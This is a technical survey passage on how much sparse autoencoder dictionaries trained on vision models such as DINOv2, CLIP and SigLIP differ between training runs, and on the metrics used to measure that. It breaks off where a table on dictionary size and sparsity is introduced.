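# Run-to-run instability of sparse autoencoder dictionaries trained on vision models

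## How sparse autoencoders describe what a vision model computes

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activations of a larger network as sums of a few directions from a learned list. Interpretability researchers, who study what neural networks compute, read these directions as the larger network's concepts, such as blue feathers, sand, or the edge of a petal. Training starts from random numbers, and two runs on the same vision model often produce different lists. This run-to-run instability matters because researchers who use SAEs usually treat the directions as facts about the vision model.

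### From an image to activations

Most of the vision models in this literature are vision transformers. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer et al., 2020) adapted this design from language processing. The model cuts an image into square patches. A colour image 224 pixels on a side yields 14 × 14 = 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, which a learned linear map turns into a vector of the model's working width, also 768 in the "Base" size. The model then adds a vector that encodes the patch's position, puts an extra vector (the class token) at the front of the sequence to represent the whole image, and passes the sequence through a stack of layers, twelve in the Base size.

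In each layer, an attention step mixes information between patches, and a small network then processes each patch's vector separately. Every layer outputs a vector of 768 numbers for each patch. This vector is the patch's activation at that layer, though many papers call it a token. It reflects the patch's surroundings as well as its own pixels because of the attention steps.

Three models come up often. DINOv2, from Meta, learned from 142 million images without captions or labels (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023, *DINOv2*). CLIP, from OpenAI, learned from 400 million captioned images by predicting which caption goes with which image (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). SigLIP, from Google DeepMind, also learned from images paired with text, but it replaced CLIP's comparison across a whole batch with a loss that scores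 each pair on its own (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023, *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*).

### The sparse autoencoder

To train an SAE, a researcher picks one layer of the vision model, records its activations over many images and fits a small network to them. The vision model itself stays fixed. Let $x$ be one activation, a vector of $d$ numbers. The SAE encodes it as $m$ coefficients and decodes these back into $d$ numbers:

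$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b.$$

Here $b$ is a learned offset, often initialized to the mean activation. The encoder takes the dot product of $x - b$ with each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ and adds the corresponding entry of $b_{\text{enc}}$ to get a pre-activation. The nonlinearity $\sigma$ sets most pre-activations to zero, and the result is the code $z$, a vector of $m$ nonnegative coefficients.

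The columns $d_1, \dots, d_m$ of the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ are called atoms, and together they form the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each atom by its coefficient and adds the results to $b$, so $\hat{x} = b + z_1 d_1 + \dots + z_m d_m$. A feature is an atom together with the encoder weights and the code that activate it. Some papers call a feature a "latent" or a "concept".

Training adjusts all these weights to make the reconstruction error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$ small while keeping the code sparse. Making the code sparser generally increases this error, and SAE designs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity.

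The oldest of the common designs uses the ReLU function, $\sigma(u) = \max(0, u)$, and adds a penalty to the loss. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write it as

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1,$$

where the L1 norm $\|z\|_1$ is the sum of the coefficients and $\lambda$ sets the price of each unit. The trouble is that this charges for the size of the coefficients as well as for their number. Suppose $x - b$ consists of an amount $a$ of one unit-length atom and nothing else. Minimising $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$ gives $z = a - \lambda/2$ (for $a$ above $\lambda/2$), so the penalty drags the coefficient below its true value. Researchers call this shrinkage. The penalty also has a loophole: halving every coefficient while doubling the length of every atom cuts the cost and leaves $\hat{x}$ unchanged. For this reason, as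 Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, explain, training usually holds the atoms at unit length.

Gao and colleagues dropped the penalty. Their TopK autoencoder keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations for each activation, sets the rest to zero and trains only on reconstruction error. BatchTopK, a variant that the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also covers, selects the largest pre-activations across a whole batch, so $k$ is an average and some activations can use more atoms than others.

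Rajamanoharan and colleagues proposed JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own learned threshold $\theta$. Pre-activations above $\theta$ pass through unchanged, and those below become zero. The penalty is $\lambda\|z\|_0$, where $\|z\|_0$ is the number of nonzero coefficients, regardless of size. A tiny shift in $\theta$ usually leaves this number unchanged, so the penalty provides no gradient for learning $\theta$ by ordinary gradient descent. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead use the pre-activations close to $\theta$ to estimate how the average loss would change if $\theta$ shifted.

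### One activation, worked through

This example uses invented numbers, with $d = 2$, $m = 4$, offset $b = (1, 1)$ and atoms $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$, $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(-0.8, 0.6)$. Each encoder row equals its atom to keep the arithmetic short. The activation is $x = (2.28, 2.54)$.

Subtracting the offset leaves $(1.28, 1.54)$. Its dot products with the four encoder rows are 1.28, 1.54, 2.00 and −0.10. The nonlinearity determines what happens next:

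| Nonlinearity | Code $z$ | Reconstruction $\hat{x}$ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, encoder bias 0 | (1.28, 1.54, 2.00, 0) | (3.48, 4.14) | 4.00 |
| ReLU, encoder bias −1.6 | (0, 0, 0.40, 0) | (1.24, 1.32) | 2.57 |
| TopK, k = 1 | (0, 0, 2.00, 0) | (2.20, 2.60) | 0.01 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 1.6 | (0, 0, 2.00, 0) | (2.20, 2.60) | 0.01 |

TopK keeps only the third atom, and decoding gives $(1, 1) + 2 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, 2.6)$, which is nearly right. ReLU with no bias also keeps the first two atoms, which overlap with the third, so the reconstruction overshoots. A bias of −1.6 sets their coefficients to zero, but it also reduces the third coefficient by 1.6. Training could compensate by making the third encoder row 1.8 times as long, since 3.6 − 1.6 = 2. But an activation containing half as much of that atom would then get a coefficient of 0.2 instead of 1. JumpReLU avoids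 this problem because its threshold determines whether a coefficient is kept without changing its size.

Real codes are much longer, and their sparsity varies widely. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained ReLU SAEs with 6,144 features each. On average, 552 features were active per token at layer 6 of DINOv2 and 223 at layer 11 of SigLIP. A BatchTopK dictionary in *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) used 32 of its 8,192 features.

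### The dictionary-learning family

SAEs are a recent member of an old family of methods. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, the paper that introduced a variant with atoms tied to the data, put the family under one objective. Stack $n$ activations as the rows of a matrix $A$, their codes as the rows of $Z$ and the atoms as the rows of $D$. Every method then looks for

$$\min_{Z,\,D}\ \|A - ZD\|_F^2,$$

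where the expression is the sum of all squared entries of the difference. The methods part ways over what they allow $Z$ and $D$ to be.

| Method | Constraint | What each activation becomes |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | Each row of $Z$ has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere | The nearest cluster centre |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Atoms have unit length and are perpendicular to one another | A sum of up to $d$ directions, with weights of either sign |
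| Nonnegative matrix factorisation (NMF) | No negative entries in $Z$ or $D$ | A purely additive mixture |
| SAE | An encoder network computes $Z$, with at most $K$ nonzero entries per row | A short sum from a long list |

Much of the SAE's practical appeal comes from its encoder. Solvers for k-means, PCA and NMF typically don't use backpropagation and aren't designed to process data in small batches. An SAE is trained with backpropagation on small batches, like other neural networks. Fel and colleagues trained theirs for 50 passes through ImageNet, with more than 250 million DINOv2 tokens per pass.

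The SAEs also reconstructed activations better. With 2,000 atoms and codes that were 90% zeros, a TopK SAE explained 89.5% of the variance in DINOv2's activations, compared with 67.4% for semi-NMF and 55.5% for convex-NMF, two relatives of NMF that accept negative activations. Reconstruction was the main argument for adopting SAEs in vision, but a good score does not rule out that another dictionary would have scored just as well.

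### Why the dictionary has more atoms than dimensions

The toy dictionary above has four atoms in two dimensions. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) call a dictionary overcomplete when it has more atoms than dimensions ($m > d$), and nearly all SAE dictionaries for vision models are overcomplete. Fel and colleagues used five times as many atoms as dimensions by default, which gives 3,840 atoms for DINOv2. Others use up to 32 times as many atoms as dimensions.

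Researchers use sparse autoencoders because many single neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. A method limited to perpendicular directions could list at most 768 concepts for a model of width 768. A sparse autoencoder's dictionary can be longer, but it is usable only if few of its entries apply to any one token. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses that researchers can hope activations have this property but cannot guarantee it.

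An overcomplete dictionary can represent the same vector in many ways, so a preference for short codes is needed to select one. In the toy example, the activation also equals $b + 1.28\,d_1 + 1.54\,d_2$ exactly.

### What researchers do with features

The most common use of an SAE is to name its features. A researcher looks at the image patches on which a feature has its largest coefficients and writes down what they share. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 24,576 features on CLIP and found that feature 6,909 responds to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. They called it a "Brazil" feature and concluded that CLIP has learned country-specific visual patterns. For the name to describe CLIP and not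 just this SAE, another SAE trained on CLIP would have to contain the same feature, though probably under a different number, since the order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary.

Researchers also use features to edit activations. Stevens and colleagues encode an activation, set one coefficient to zero, decode, and add back the SAE's original reconstruction error. The result is $x - z_k d_k$, the original activation minus feature $k$'s contribution. Li calls this operation an ablation and applies it to every token of a layer before running the later layers.

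When Stevens and colleagues suppressed a "blue feathers" feature in a picture of a blue jay, a classifier built on CLIP switched its answer to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. Suppressing a "sand" feature in DINOv2 made a segmentation model relabel sand as "earth, ground" and "water", with little change to the rest of the scene. These results show that the removed directions affected the output, but they do not by themselves show that those directions are the model's own units, because subtracting a different direction learned by a second SAE might have worked as well or better.

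*A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* ran the same editing test on fifteen dictionaries. With dictionary size and sparsity fixed, results from different seeds differed by up to 18.4 points. All fifteen dictionaries beat a random direction, but only two beat the much simpler method of subtracting one group's average activation from another's. An edit using features from a single seed would have been weak evidence about SAEs in general.

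Comparisons between models depend most on the assumption that an SAE's features reflect the model rather than the particular training run. Stevens and colleagues searched an SAE trained on DINOv2 for a counterpart to the Brazil feature. The best candidate did respond to the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet images that activated it most were of lamps. They took this as evidence that a model trained without language lacks the concept. If a second SAE trained on DINOv2 had a clean Brazil feature, however, the lamp result would be due to the first SAE's training run, not to DINOv2. Thasarathan and colleagues instead train a single SAE jointly on DINOv2, SigLIP and a supervised vision transformer, which forces the three to share one list of concepts. Joint training shows which concepts correspond across models, but not whether a second joint training run would produce the same list.

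Li explicitly states the common premise that a feature belongs to the vision model and not to one training run, and says that carrying an ablation from one SAE to another assumes this. Paulo and Belrose (2025) report in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that some people who study language models hold a stronger version, expecting SAEs to find the true features that a model uses.

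### What can differ between two runs

A run is one complete training of an SAE from one seed, the number that starts the random number generator. Two runs of the same recipe share the vision model, the layer, the number of atoms, the sparsity setting and the length of training. Several things can still differ:

- **The initial weights.** Stevens and colleagues, for example, draw both the encoder and the decoder matrix at random, so every atom begins as a random direction.
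- **The order of the batches.** Training updates the weights after each batch of activations, and shuffling changes which activations come early, when the atoms are still close to where they started.
- **The data sample.** Stevens and colleagues train on 100 million activations drawn at random from a larger pool. A new draw gives a slightly different training set.

Studies of instability vary different things between runs. Paulo and Belrose changed only the seed for the initial weights. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) changed the seeds for both initialisation and training while keeping the data and all settings fixed. Fel and colleagues compared four runs that differed only in seed, and separately perturbed 5% or 10% of the dataset. None of this changes the vision model, so a feature that belongs to the model should appear in every run. How many features do, and what can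 a researcher still claim about the model from those that don't?

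## Measuring whether two dictionaries are the same

To count the features that recur, researchers need a rule for when atoms from different runs are the same. Since the order of the atoms is arbitrary, they compare the atoms' directions. The cosine similarity of two atoms is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite.

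Two dictionaries of $m$ atoms give an $m \times m$ table of cosines. Here is an invented one for two runs, A and B, with three atoms each:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Most published measures reduce such a table to a single number, and they lose different things in doing so.

### Pairing the atoms

The stability score that Fel and colleagues use pairs each atom of one run with exactly one atom of the other and picks the pairing with the highest total. For unit-length atoms $d_i$ and $d'_j$,

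$$\text{Stability}(D, D') = \max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \langle d_i,\, d'_{\pi(i)} \rangle,$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings. There are $m!$ of these, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without trying them all.

In the example, the pairing with the highest total matches A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3. The total is 0.90 + 0.92 + 0.40 = 2.22, so the score is 2.22 / 3 = 0.74. A1's nearest neighbour is B1, at 0.95, but pairing them leaves A2 with B2 at 0.60 and lowers the total to 0.95 + 0.60 + 0.40 = 1.95. Some papers report one minus the score, which is 0.26 here. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) call this the normalised Hungarian distance in *Ablating Archetypes*.

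Papers also differ in how they handle signs. Fel and colleagues' formula allows an atom's sign to be flipped during pairing, and Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, take the absolute value of each cosine, so both treat $d$ and $-d$ as the same direction. With nonnegative codes, $d$ and $-d$ are not interchangeable, because an activation that contains $2d$ cannot be rebuilt from $-d$ and a positive coefficient.

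The mean nearest-neighbour cosine drops the one-to-one rule and averages the largest entry in each row, which gives (0.95 + 0.92 + 0.40) / 3 = 0.757. It takes less compute, and Brzozowski and Chung use it to follow two runs throughout training. However, several atoms can have the same nearest neighbour. Here B1 is the nearest neighbour of both A1 and A2, and B2 is the nearest neighbour of none. The result also depends on the direction of comparison, since the largest entries in the columns average 0.75. If run A consisted of 2,000 copies of one atom that B also contains, the score from A to B would be 1, although almost nothing in B would have a counterpart in A. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) averages the two directions, which reduces the problem.

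The two rules have given similar results on trained dictionaries so far. Paulo and Belrose found that the Hungarian algorithm matched most features to their nearest neighbour. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) applied both rules to SAEs trained on the language model GPT-2. The overlap between the two sets of matched features was 97.8% of their union.

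A much looser measure, which Fel and colleagues call max cosine, is the highest value in the whole table, 0.95 in the example. They computed it for six methods on DINOv2 with stability scores from 0.539 to 0.933, and every method scored at least 0.993. Two dictionaries of 2,000 atoms have four million pairs between them, and one near-perfect pair is enough for a high score. Max cosine is an upper bound on agreement, as they point out, but it cannot distinguish stable methods from unstable ones.

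### Counting the atoms that recur

To measure how many atoms reappear in the other dictionary, which an average does not show, researchers set a similarity threshold, usually 0.7, and report the share of atoms with a counterpart above it. In the example, this share is two thirds.

A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, and projecting an atom onto a counterpart at that angle keeps only 49% of its squared length. The threshold is therefore a loose test of whether two atoms share a direction, although unrelated directions in a 768-dimensional space almost never come that close. Thresholding also discards how far above or below 0.7 a pair falls, so a pair at 0.69 counts the same as a pair at 0.

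Paulo and Belrose use a stricter test. They match the decoder's atoms and the encoder's rows separately, and count a feature as shared only if both matchings give it the same partner, each with a cosine of at least 0.7. The encoder weights that activate a feature are part of it, so two features with the same atom but different encoder weights should not pass. If the encoder rows in the example paired A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, neither feature would be shared, and the shared fraction would fall from two thirds to zero.

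The two measures can differ this much in practice. Jedryszek and Crook trained SAEs with 1,568 features each directly on MNIST, a dataset of small handwritten-digit images. In one setting, 48.28% of atoms had a counterpart above 0.7 in another run, but only 1.74% of features passed the strict test. A claim that "half the features recur" would have been about right by the first measure but badly wrong by the second.

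With many runs, researchers can score each atom as well as the whole dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs and recorded, for each atom of one run, the fraction of the other 95 runs that contained an atom with a similarity of at least 0.7 to it. They call an atom stable if that fraction is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. Per-atom scores are more useful than a whole-dictionary score for studying a particular feature, but few groups working on vision models can train 96 SAEs for each layer.

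### Weighting atoms by use

All of these measures give the same weight to an atom that appears in half the images and to one that appears in a handful. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, separate them by energy, which they define as an atom's average coefficient over a dataset:

$$\text{Energy}_i = \mathbb{E}[z_i].$$

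They rank each run's atoms by energy and compute the stability score on only the top $k$ from each. The choice of $k$ can change whether the dictionaries appear to be the same. For five SAEs trained on SigLIP2, the score was 0.16 over all 4,096 atoms and 0.92 over the top 512, which accounted for about 99% of the energy.

The same idea works without a cutoff. The energies become weights $w_i$ that sum to one, and the score is the weighted mean $\sum_i w_i \langle d_i, d'_{\pi(i)} \rangle$ of the matched cosines. If A1, A2 and A3 have weights of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, the score is 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.35 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.882, compared with 0.74 unweighted, because the poorly matched A3 has little weight.

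Whether weighting improves the score depends on the use. A high weighted score means that the runs agree on most of what they use to rebuild activations. It is only weak evidence that a rare feature, such as one for a single country, will recur across runs. Rare features can still be coherent. Papadimitriou and colleagues found that some of the unstable low-energy atoms responded to yaks and to Valentine's Day hearts.

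The definition of energy also matters. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) uses the average squared coefficient, $\mathbb{E}[z_i^2]$. Suppose one feature is active on 10% of tokens with coefficient 1, and another on 1% of tokens with coefficient 10. Both have an average coefficient of 0.1, but their average squares are 0.1 and 1, so the rarer feature gets ten times the weight.

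Suvorikova and colleagues also drop the assumption that each feature has one counterpart. Suppose run A has a single dog feature, and run B has two features with the same atom, one active on dogs indoors and the other on dogs outdoors. A one-to-one matching gives A's dog feature to one of them and forces the other to take an unrelated partner. Their method instead treats each feature's share of the energy as a quantity of mass and looks for the cheapest way to move all of A's mass onto B's:

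$$\min_{P \ge 0}\ \sum_{j,k} P_{jk}\, c_{jk}, \qquad \sum_k P_{jk} = a_j, \quad \sum_j P_{jk} = b_k.$$

Here $a_j$ and $b_k$ are the energy shares in the two runs, $P_{jk}$ is the mass that moves from feature $j$ to feature $k$, and the transport cost $c_{jk} = 2(1 - s_{jk})$ falls as the similarity $s_{jk}$ rises. A small extra term makes the solution unique. If the two dog features in B each carry half the energy, half of A's mass goes to each. The total cost measures how much the dictionaries differ, and its terms show which features account for the difference. So far, the method has been applied to language models.

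### Comparing codes instead of directions

Two runs could learn the same atoms and still use them on different images. To check this, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, keep the pairing $\pi$ that the atoms' directions give and correlate the codes:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \operatorname{corr}\big(z_i,\, z'_{\pi(i)}\big).$$

The function corr is the Pearson correlation between two features' coefficients over a sample of tokens, and MCC stands for mean coefficient correlation. In the running example, suppose the coefficients of the matched pairs correlate at 0.85, 0.30 and 0.10. The MCC is then 0.42, while the stability score is 0.74. Most of the gap comes from A2 and B1, which point in almost the same direction (0.92) but rarely fire together.

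Song and colleagues' Pairwise Dictionary Mean Correlation Coefficient (PW-MCC) is the mean absolute cosine of matched atoms, which is close to Fel and colleagues' stability score. Despite its name, it doesn't use codes, so an "MCC of 0.8" can refer to either a correlation between codes or a cosine between atoms.

Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two features can have a cosine of 1 and a code similarity of 0, or the reverse, even when both SAEs reconstruct every activation exactly. Their code similarity, $\mathbb{E}[z_j z'_k] / \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[z_j^2]\,\mathbb{E}[z_k'^2]}$, resembles a correlation without the subtraction of means. The indoor and outdoor dog features share an atom but are never active together, so their cosine is 1 and their code similarity is 0. The reverse happens when two perpendicular atoms always appear together in equal amounts, perhaps one for a bicycle's wheels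 and one for its frame. Their cosine is 0, but their codes are identical, so their code similarity is 1.

Real dictionaries fall between these extremes, but the two measures can rank methods differently. Choi and colleagues compared seven methods on CLIP, each with 12,288 atoms and three runs. An ordinary TopK SAE had a mean matched cosine of 0.558 and an MCC of 0.499. MP-SAE, which chooses atoms one at a time based on what the earlier ones left unexplained, had more similar atom directions across runs (a cosine of 0.694), but its codes, which record when each atom is used, were much less similar (an MCC of 0.276).

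The pairing could have caused this, since it was based only on directions. Choi and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with a pairing based on how strongly each feature responded to each of 50,000 images. The MCC for MP-SAE rose only to 0.288, and for TopK it stayed at 0.498. The ranking of the seven methods also stayed the same, except that MP-SAE and a close rival swapped places when compared on directions. Comparing directions or codes does not test whether removing matched features has the same effect on the vision model.

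### The level that chance reaches

Two unrelated dictionaries still get a matched score above zero, so zero is the wrong baseline. Each atom is paired with the most similar of thousands of candidates, and with that many, the closest one is always somewhat similar by chance.

The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.036 for $d = 768$. The largest of $m$ such values lies roughly $\sqrt{2 \ln m}$ standard deviations above the average, so the best match for an atom has a cosine near

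$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln m}{d}} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln 2000}{768}} \approx 0.14$$

for a dictionary of 2,000 atoms. The size of the dictionary hardly matters, because it enters through a logarithm, and 4,096 atoms give 0.15. The formula runs a little high at these sizes. Brzozowski and Chung measured two dictionaries of 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions before any training and found a mean nearest-neighbour cosine of about 0.12. (The comparison is rough, since their starting atoms were random mixtures of cluster centres and not evenly spread directions.) Papadimitriou and colleagues' 0.16 for SigLIP2 is thus close to what unrelated dictionaries would score.

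The number of dimensions matters more, and 768 may be too high. Atoms fitted to the same data tend to concentrate in the directions in which the data vary. Fel and colleagues estimate that a TopK dictionary for DINOv2 spreads over about 372 effective dimensions. With $d = 372$, the formula gives 0.20. Two dictionaries could reach that level by covering the same region of the space, without sharing any concepts.

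### Offsets, duplicates and dead atoms

A high score, even one above chance, can have causes other than shared concepts. One is that a vision model's activations may not be centred at the origin, from which cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors. If every vector contains the same large offset, they all point in roughly the same direction, so their cosine similarity is high. Brzozowski and Chung compare this to a distant galaxy, whose stars lie in nearly the same direction from Earth even though they are far apart.

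They measured the effect on DINOv2 by grouping patch activations from pictures of rabbits with k-means and comparing the cluster centres. The average cosine between two centres was 0.298. After centring, which means subtracting the mean activation, it was −0.001. The offset does not have to be very large to do this. Take two vectors $\mu + u$ and $\mu + v$, where the offset $\mu$ is perpendicular to $u$ and $v$, and where $u$ and $v$ have the same length $r$. Their cosine is

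$$\frac{\|\mu\|^2 + r^2 \cos(u, v)}{\|\mu\|^2 + r^2}.$$

When $u$ and $v$ are unrelated, the measured cosine is 0.298 if the offset is 0.65 times as long as $r$. The same offset raises a true cosine of 0.57 to 0.70, which passes the usual threshold. Pictures of a single kind of animal have more in common than a varied collection of images, so the offset over all of ImageNet may be different.

This distortion affects some methods more than others. An ordinary SAE has a vector $b$ to absorb the mean, so its atoms can describe departures from the mean. Methods that build their atoms out of data points include the mean in every atom, so uncentred cosines make their dictionaries look more alike than they are. Fel and colleagues write that they standardised each coordinate of their activations, which would have removed the mean. Brzozowski and Chung looked for this step in the public notebook and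 code library and did not find it.

Duplicate atoms also create easy matches. Suppose two runs have ten atoms each. In each run, seven atoms are copies of one direction that both runs found, and the other three match nothing in the opposite run. If unrelated pairs score 0.14, the stability score is (7 × 1 + 3 × 0.14) / 10 = 0.74. Merging the copies leaves four distinct directions per run, only one of them shared, and the score drops to 0.36. Choi and colleagues saw the same pattern on CLIP. One variant of their method scored 0.85 with thousands of duplicate atoms, and its score fell when they removed the copies. The 0.78 scored by a variant with almost no duplicates is more impressive.

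A stability score is therefore easier to trust alongside a measure of redundancy. Fel and colleagues report coherence, the highest cosine between any two atoms of the same dictionary. The three methods in their comparison with stability above 0.92 had coherences of at least 0.973, while the three ordinary SAEs ranged from 0.560 to 0.838. This hints at duplicates in the stable dictionaries but does not show how many, because one close pair is enough to produce a high coherence.

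Dead atoms, which never activate, usually lower the score. Reconstruction error gives such an atom no training signal, so it stays near its random starting direction and matches its partner no better than chance. If two runs agreed perfectly on half their atoms and the other half were dead, with a chance-level similarity of 0.14, they would score only (1 + 0.14) / 2 = 0.57. But if both runs start from the same dictionary, their dead atoms can remain identical and raise the score.

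The mean nearest-neighbour cosine can be misleading on its own, as Jedryszek and Crook's MNIST experiments show. Adding a penalty on large weights increased the proportion of strictly shared features from 1.74% to 12.54% (22.50% among live features). But the mean cosine fell from 0.478 to 0.386, which would suggest that the runs had become less alike. It probably fell because the penalty also killed many atoms.

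### What a mean of 0.54 leaves open

Fel and colleagues' stability score for TopK SAEs on DINOv2 was 0.542. As a first approximation, they interpret this to mean that about half the concepts reappear in a new run and the other half are new and perpendicular to the old ones. The score is also compatible with very different interpretations.

A mean cosine similarity of 0.54 could arise if 47% of atoms recur exactly and the rest find only chance matches at 0.14. It could also arise if every atom has a partner at 0.54, or about 57 degrees away. No atom would then pass the 0.7 threshold, and each concept would have changed into a loosely related one. A researcher could keep about half the concept names in the first case but would have to recheck all of them in the second.

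Only the distribution of matched cosines can distinguish a uniform 0.54 from a dictionary in which half the concepts survive. In language models, this distribution tends to be split. Paulo and Belrose found two clusters of features, one with close counterparts and one with poor ones, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that most atoms reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. For vision models, Choi and colleagues plotted the consistency of individual atoms on CLIP and DINOv2, and many atoms from ordinary SAEs had low consistency. That makes a uniform 0.54 unlikely, but it does not confirm that half the concepts on DINOv2 survive, because Choi and colleagues' SAEs differed from Fel and colleagues' in size and training.

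## How much dictionaries differ between runs on vision models

The broadest measurements come from Fel and colleagues, who ran five dictionary-learning methods on ImageNet activations from four vision models: DINOv2, SigLIP, a standard vision transformer and the convolutional network ConvNeXt. They tested each method on each model at five levels of sparsity, with four seeds for each of the hundred combinations. In general, SAEs reconstructed the activations better than the older methods but agreed less from run to run.

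### SAEs and older methods on DINOv2

The most detailed numbers are for DINOv2, with 2,000 atoms and codes that are 90% zeros:

| Method | Stability score | Variance explained | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE with L1 penalty | 0.710 | 83.9% | 86.8 |
| TopK SAE | 0.542 | 89.5% | 141.6 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 0.539 | 89.9% | 128.0 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.925 | 67.4% | 5.4 |
| Convex NMF | 0.933 | 55.5% | 6.7 |

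The two SAE designs that reconstruct best are also the least stable, and the L1 design falls between them and the NMF methods in both reconstruction and stability. Fel and colleagues designed their archetypal SAE, which scored 0.927, to avoid this trade-off.

Stability is easy to achieve if the dictionary doesn't also have to describe the data well. A method that ignored the data and returned the same 2,000 directions every time would score 1. Convex NMF does use the data, and it produces similar dictionaries from run to run, but they leave 45% of the variance in DINOv2's activations unexplained.

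The stable ranks in the last column are another reason for caution about the NMF scores. Stable rank is the total squared length of the atoms divided by the part that lies along the one direction they share most. For semi-NMF, that direction accounts for 1/5.4, or about 19%, of the total, compared with 0.7% for TopK. Two unrelated semi-NMF atoms would therefore have a cosine of about 0.19. Choosing the best of 2,000 candidates would raise it to roughly 0.4, twice the chance level for TopK. That is still far below the score of 0.925, so this shared direction explains only part of the score.

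To illustrate the instability, Fel and colleagues ranked a standard SAE's concepts by their importance for the class "rabbit" and looked for the second most important one in another run. The closest concept had a cosine similarity of 0.58 (an angle of about 55 degrees), too low for them to count it as a counterpart. This example is not extreme, since the average for TopK SAEs was slightly lower. They saw a similar trend when they changed 5% or 10% of the training data.

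### Common features and rare ones

The rabbit concept mattered for its class, so instability can also affect features that people would look at. Papadimitriou and colleagues' results on SigLIP2, a later version of SigLIP, seem to conflict with this, since their stability score rose from 0.16 to 0.92 when they counted only the 512 highest-energy atoms out of 4,096.

Their setup differed from that of the DINOv2 experiments. They used BatchTopK SAEs, and each activation was a single vector for a whole image or caption from COCO, a dataset of captioned photographs. They had about 600,000 of these vectors, far fewer than the number of ImageNet tokens that Fel and colleagues used. They averaged the scores over all pairs of their five runs. The atoms that recurred stood for things like "red" or "two women", which help reconstruct many inputs.

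The scores of 0.92 for the top 512 atoms and 0.16 overall are hard to reconcile if all atoms have unit length. The top 512 would contribute 512 × 0.92 / 4,096 = 0.115 to the overall score, so the other 3,584 could average only about 0.05, less than half of what unrelated atoms would reach by chance. The explanation may be that Papadimitriou and colleagues allow atoms to be shorter than unit length. If rarely used atoms shrank during training, their dot products would be small whatever their directions, and 0.16 would understate the agreement.

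The 0.92 may also be too high because the paper's SAE has no offset $b$ to absorb the averages of the image and caption vectors, which occupy two separate narrow cones in SigLIP2's space. High-energy atoms therefore have to carry part of these averages. Many of these atoms separate images from captions almost perfectly, which suggests that part of their similarity across runs comes from the cones' directions. A score on centred data, or a chance level for the top 512 alone, would show how large this part is.

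Papadimitriou and colleagues also varied the training data, using seven mixtures that ranged from five images per caption to five captions per image. They plotted the atoms in two dimensions with UMAP, which tries to keep similar vectors close together. Mixtures with more images produced more image atoms, but the high-energy atoms stayed in similar places on the plot. The pattern was the same for CLIP and the original SigLIP. This is weaker evidence than the seed experiment because it relies on comparing plots, and two atoms can be close together on a UMAP plot even when their cosine similarity is well below 0.7.

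In language models, features that fire more often also tend to be more stable across runs, though not always. In a TopK SAE on the small model Pythia-160M, Song and colleagues found an average matched cosine of 0.51 for the rarest features and 0.96 for the most frequent. Paulo and Belrose compared nine runs on the same model and found that the rarest features tended to have no counterpart in any other run, but many unmatched features fired more often than features found in every run.

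The rabbit example can fit this pattern because ImageNet has a thousand classes, so a feature that fires only on rabbits is rare in the dataset, even if it is the second most important one for recognising a rabbit. Explaining a single class may therefore depend on low-energy features, which are the least likely to recur.

### Dictionary size and sparsity

Choi and colleagues, as part of a wider comparison of methods, trained SAEs on CLIP at three dictionary sizes and three levels of sparsity, with three seeds each. The table gives the mean matched cosine for two of the designs:

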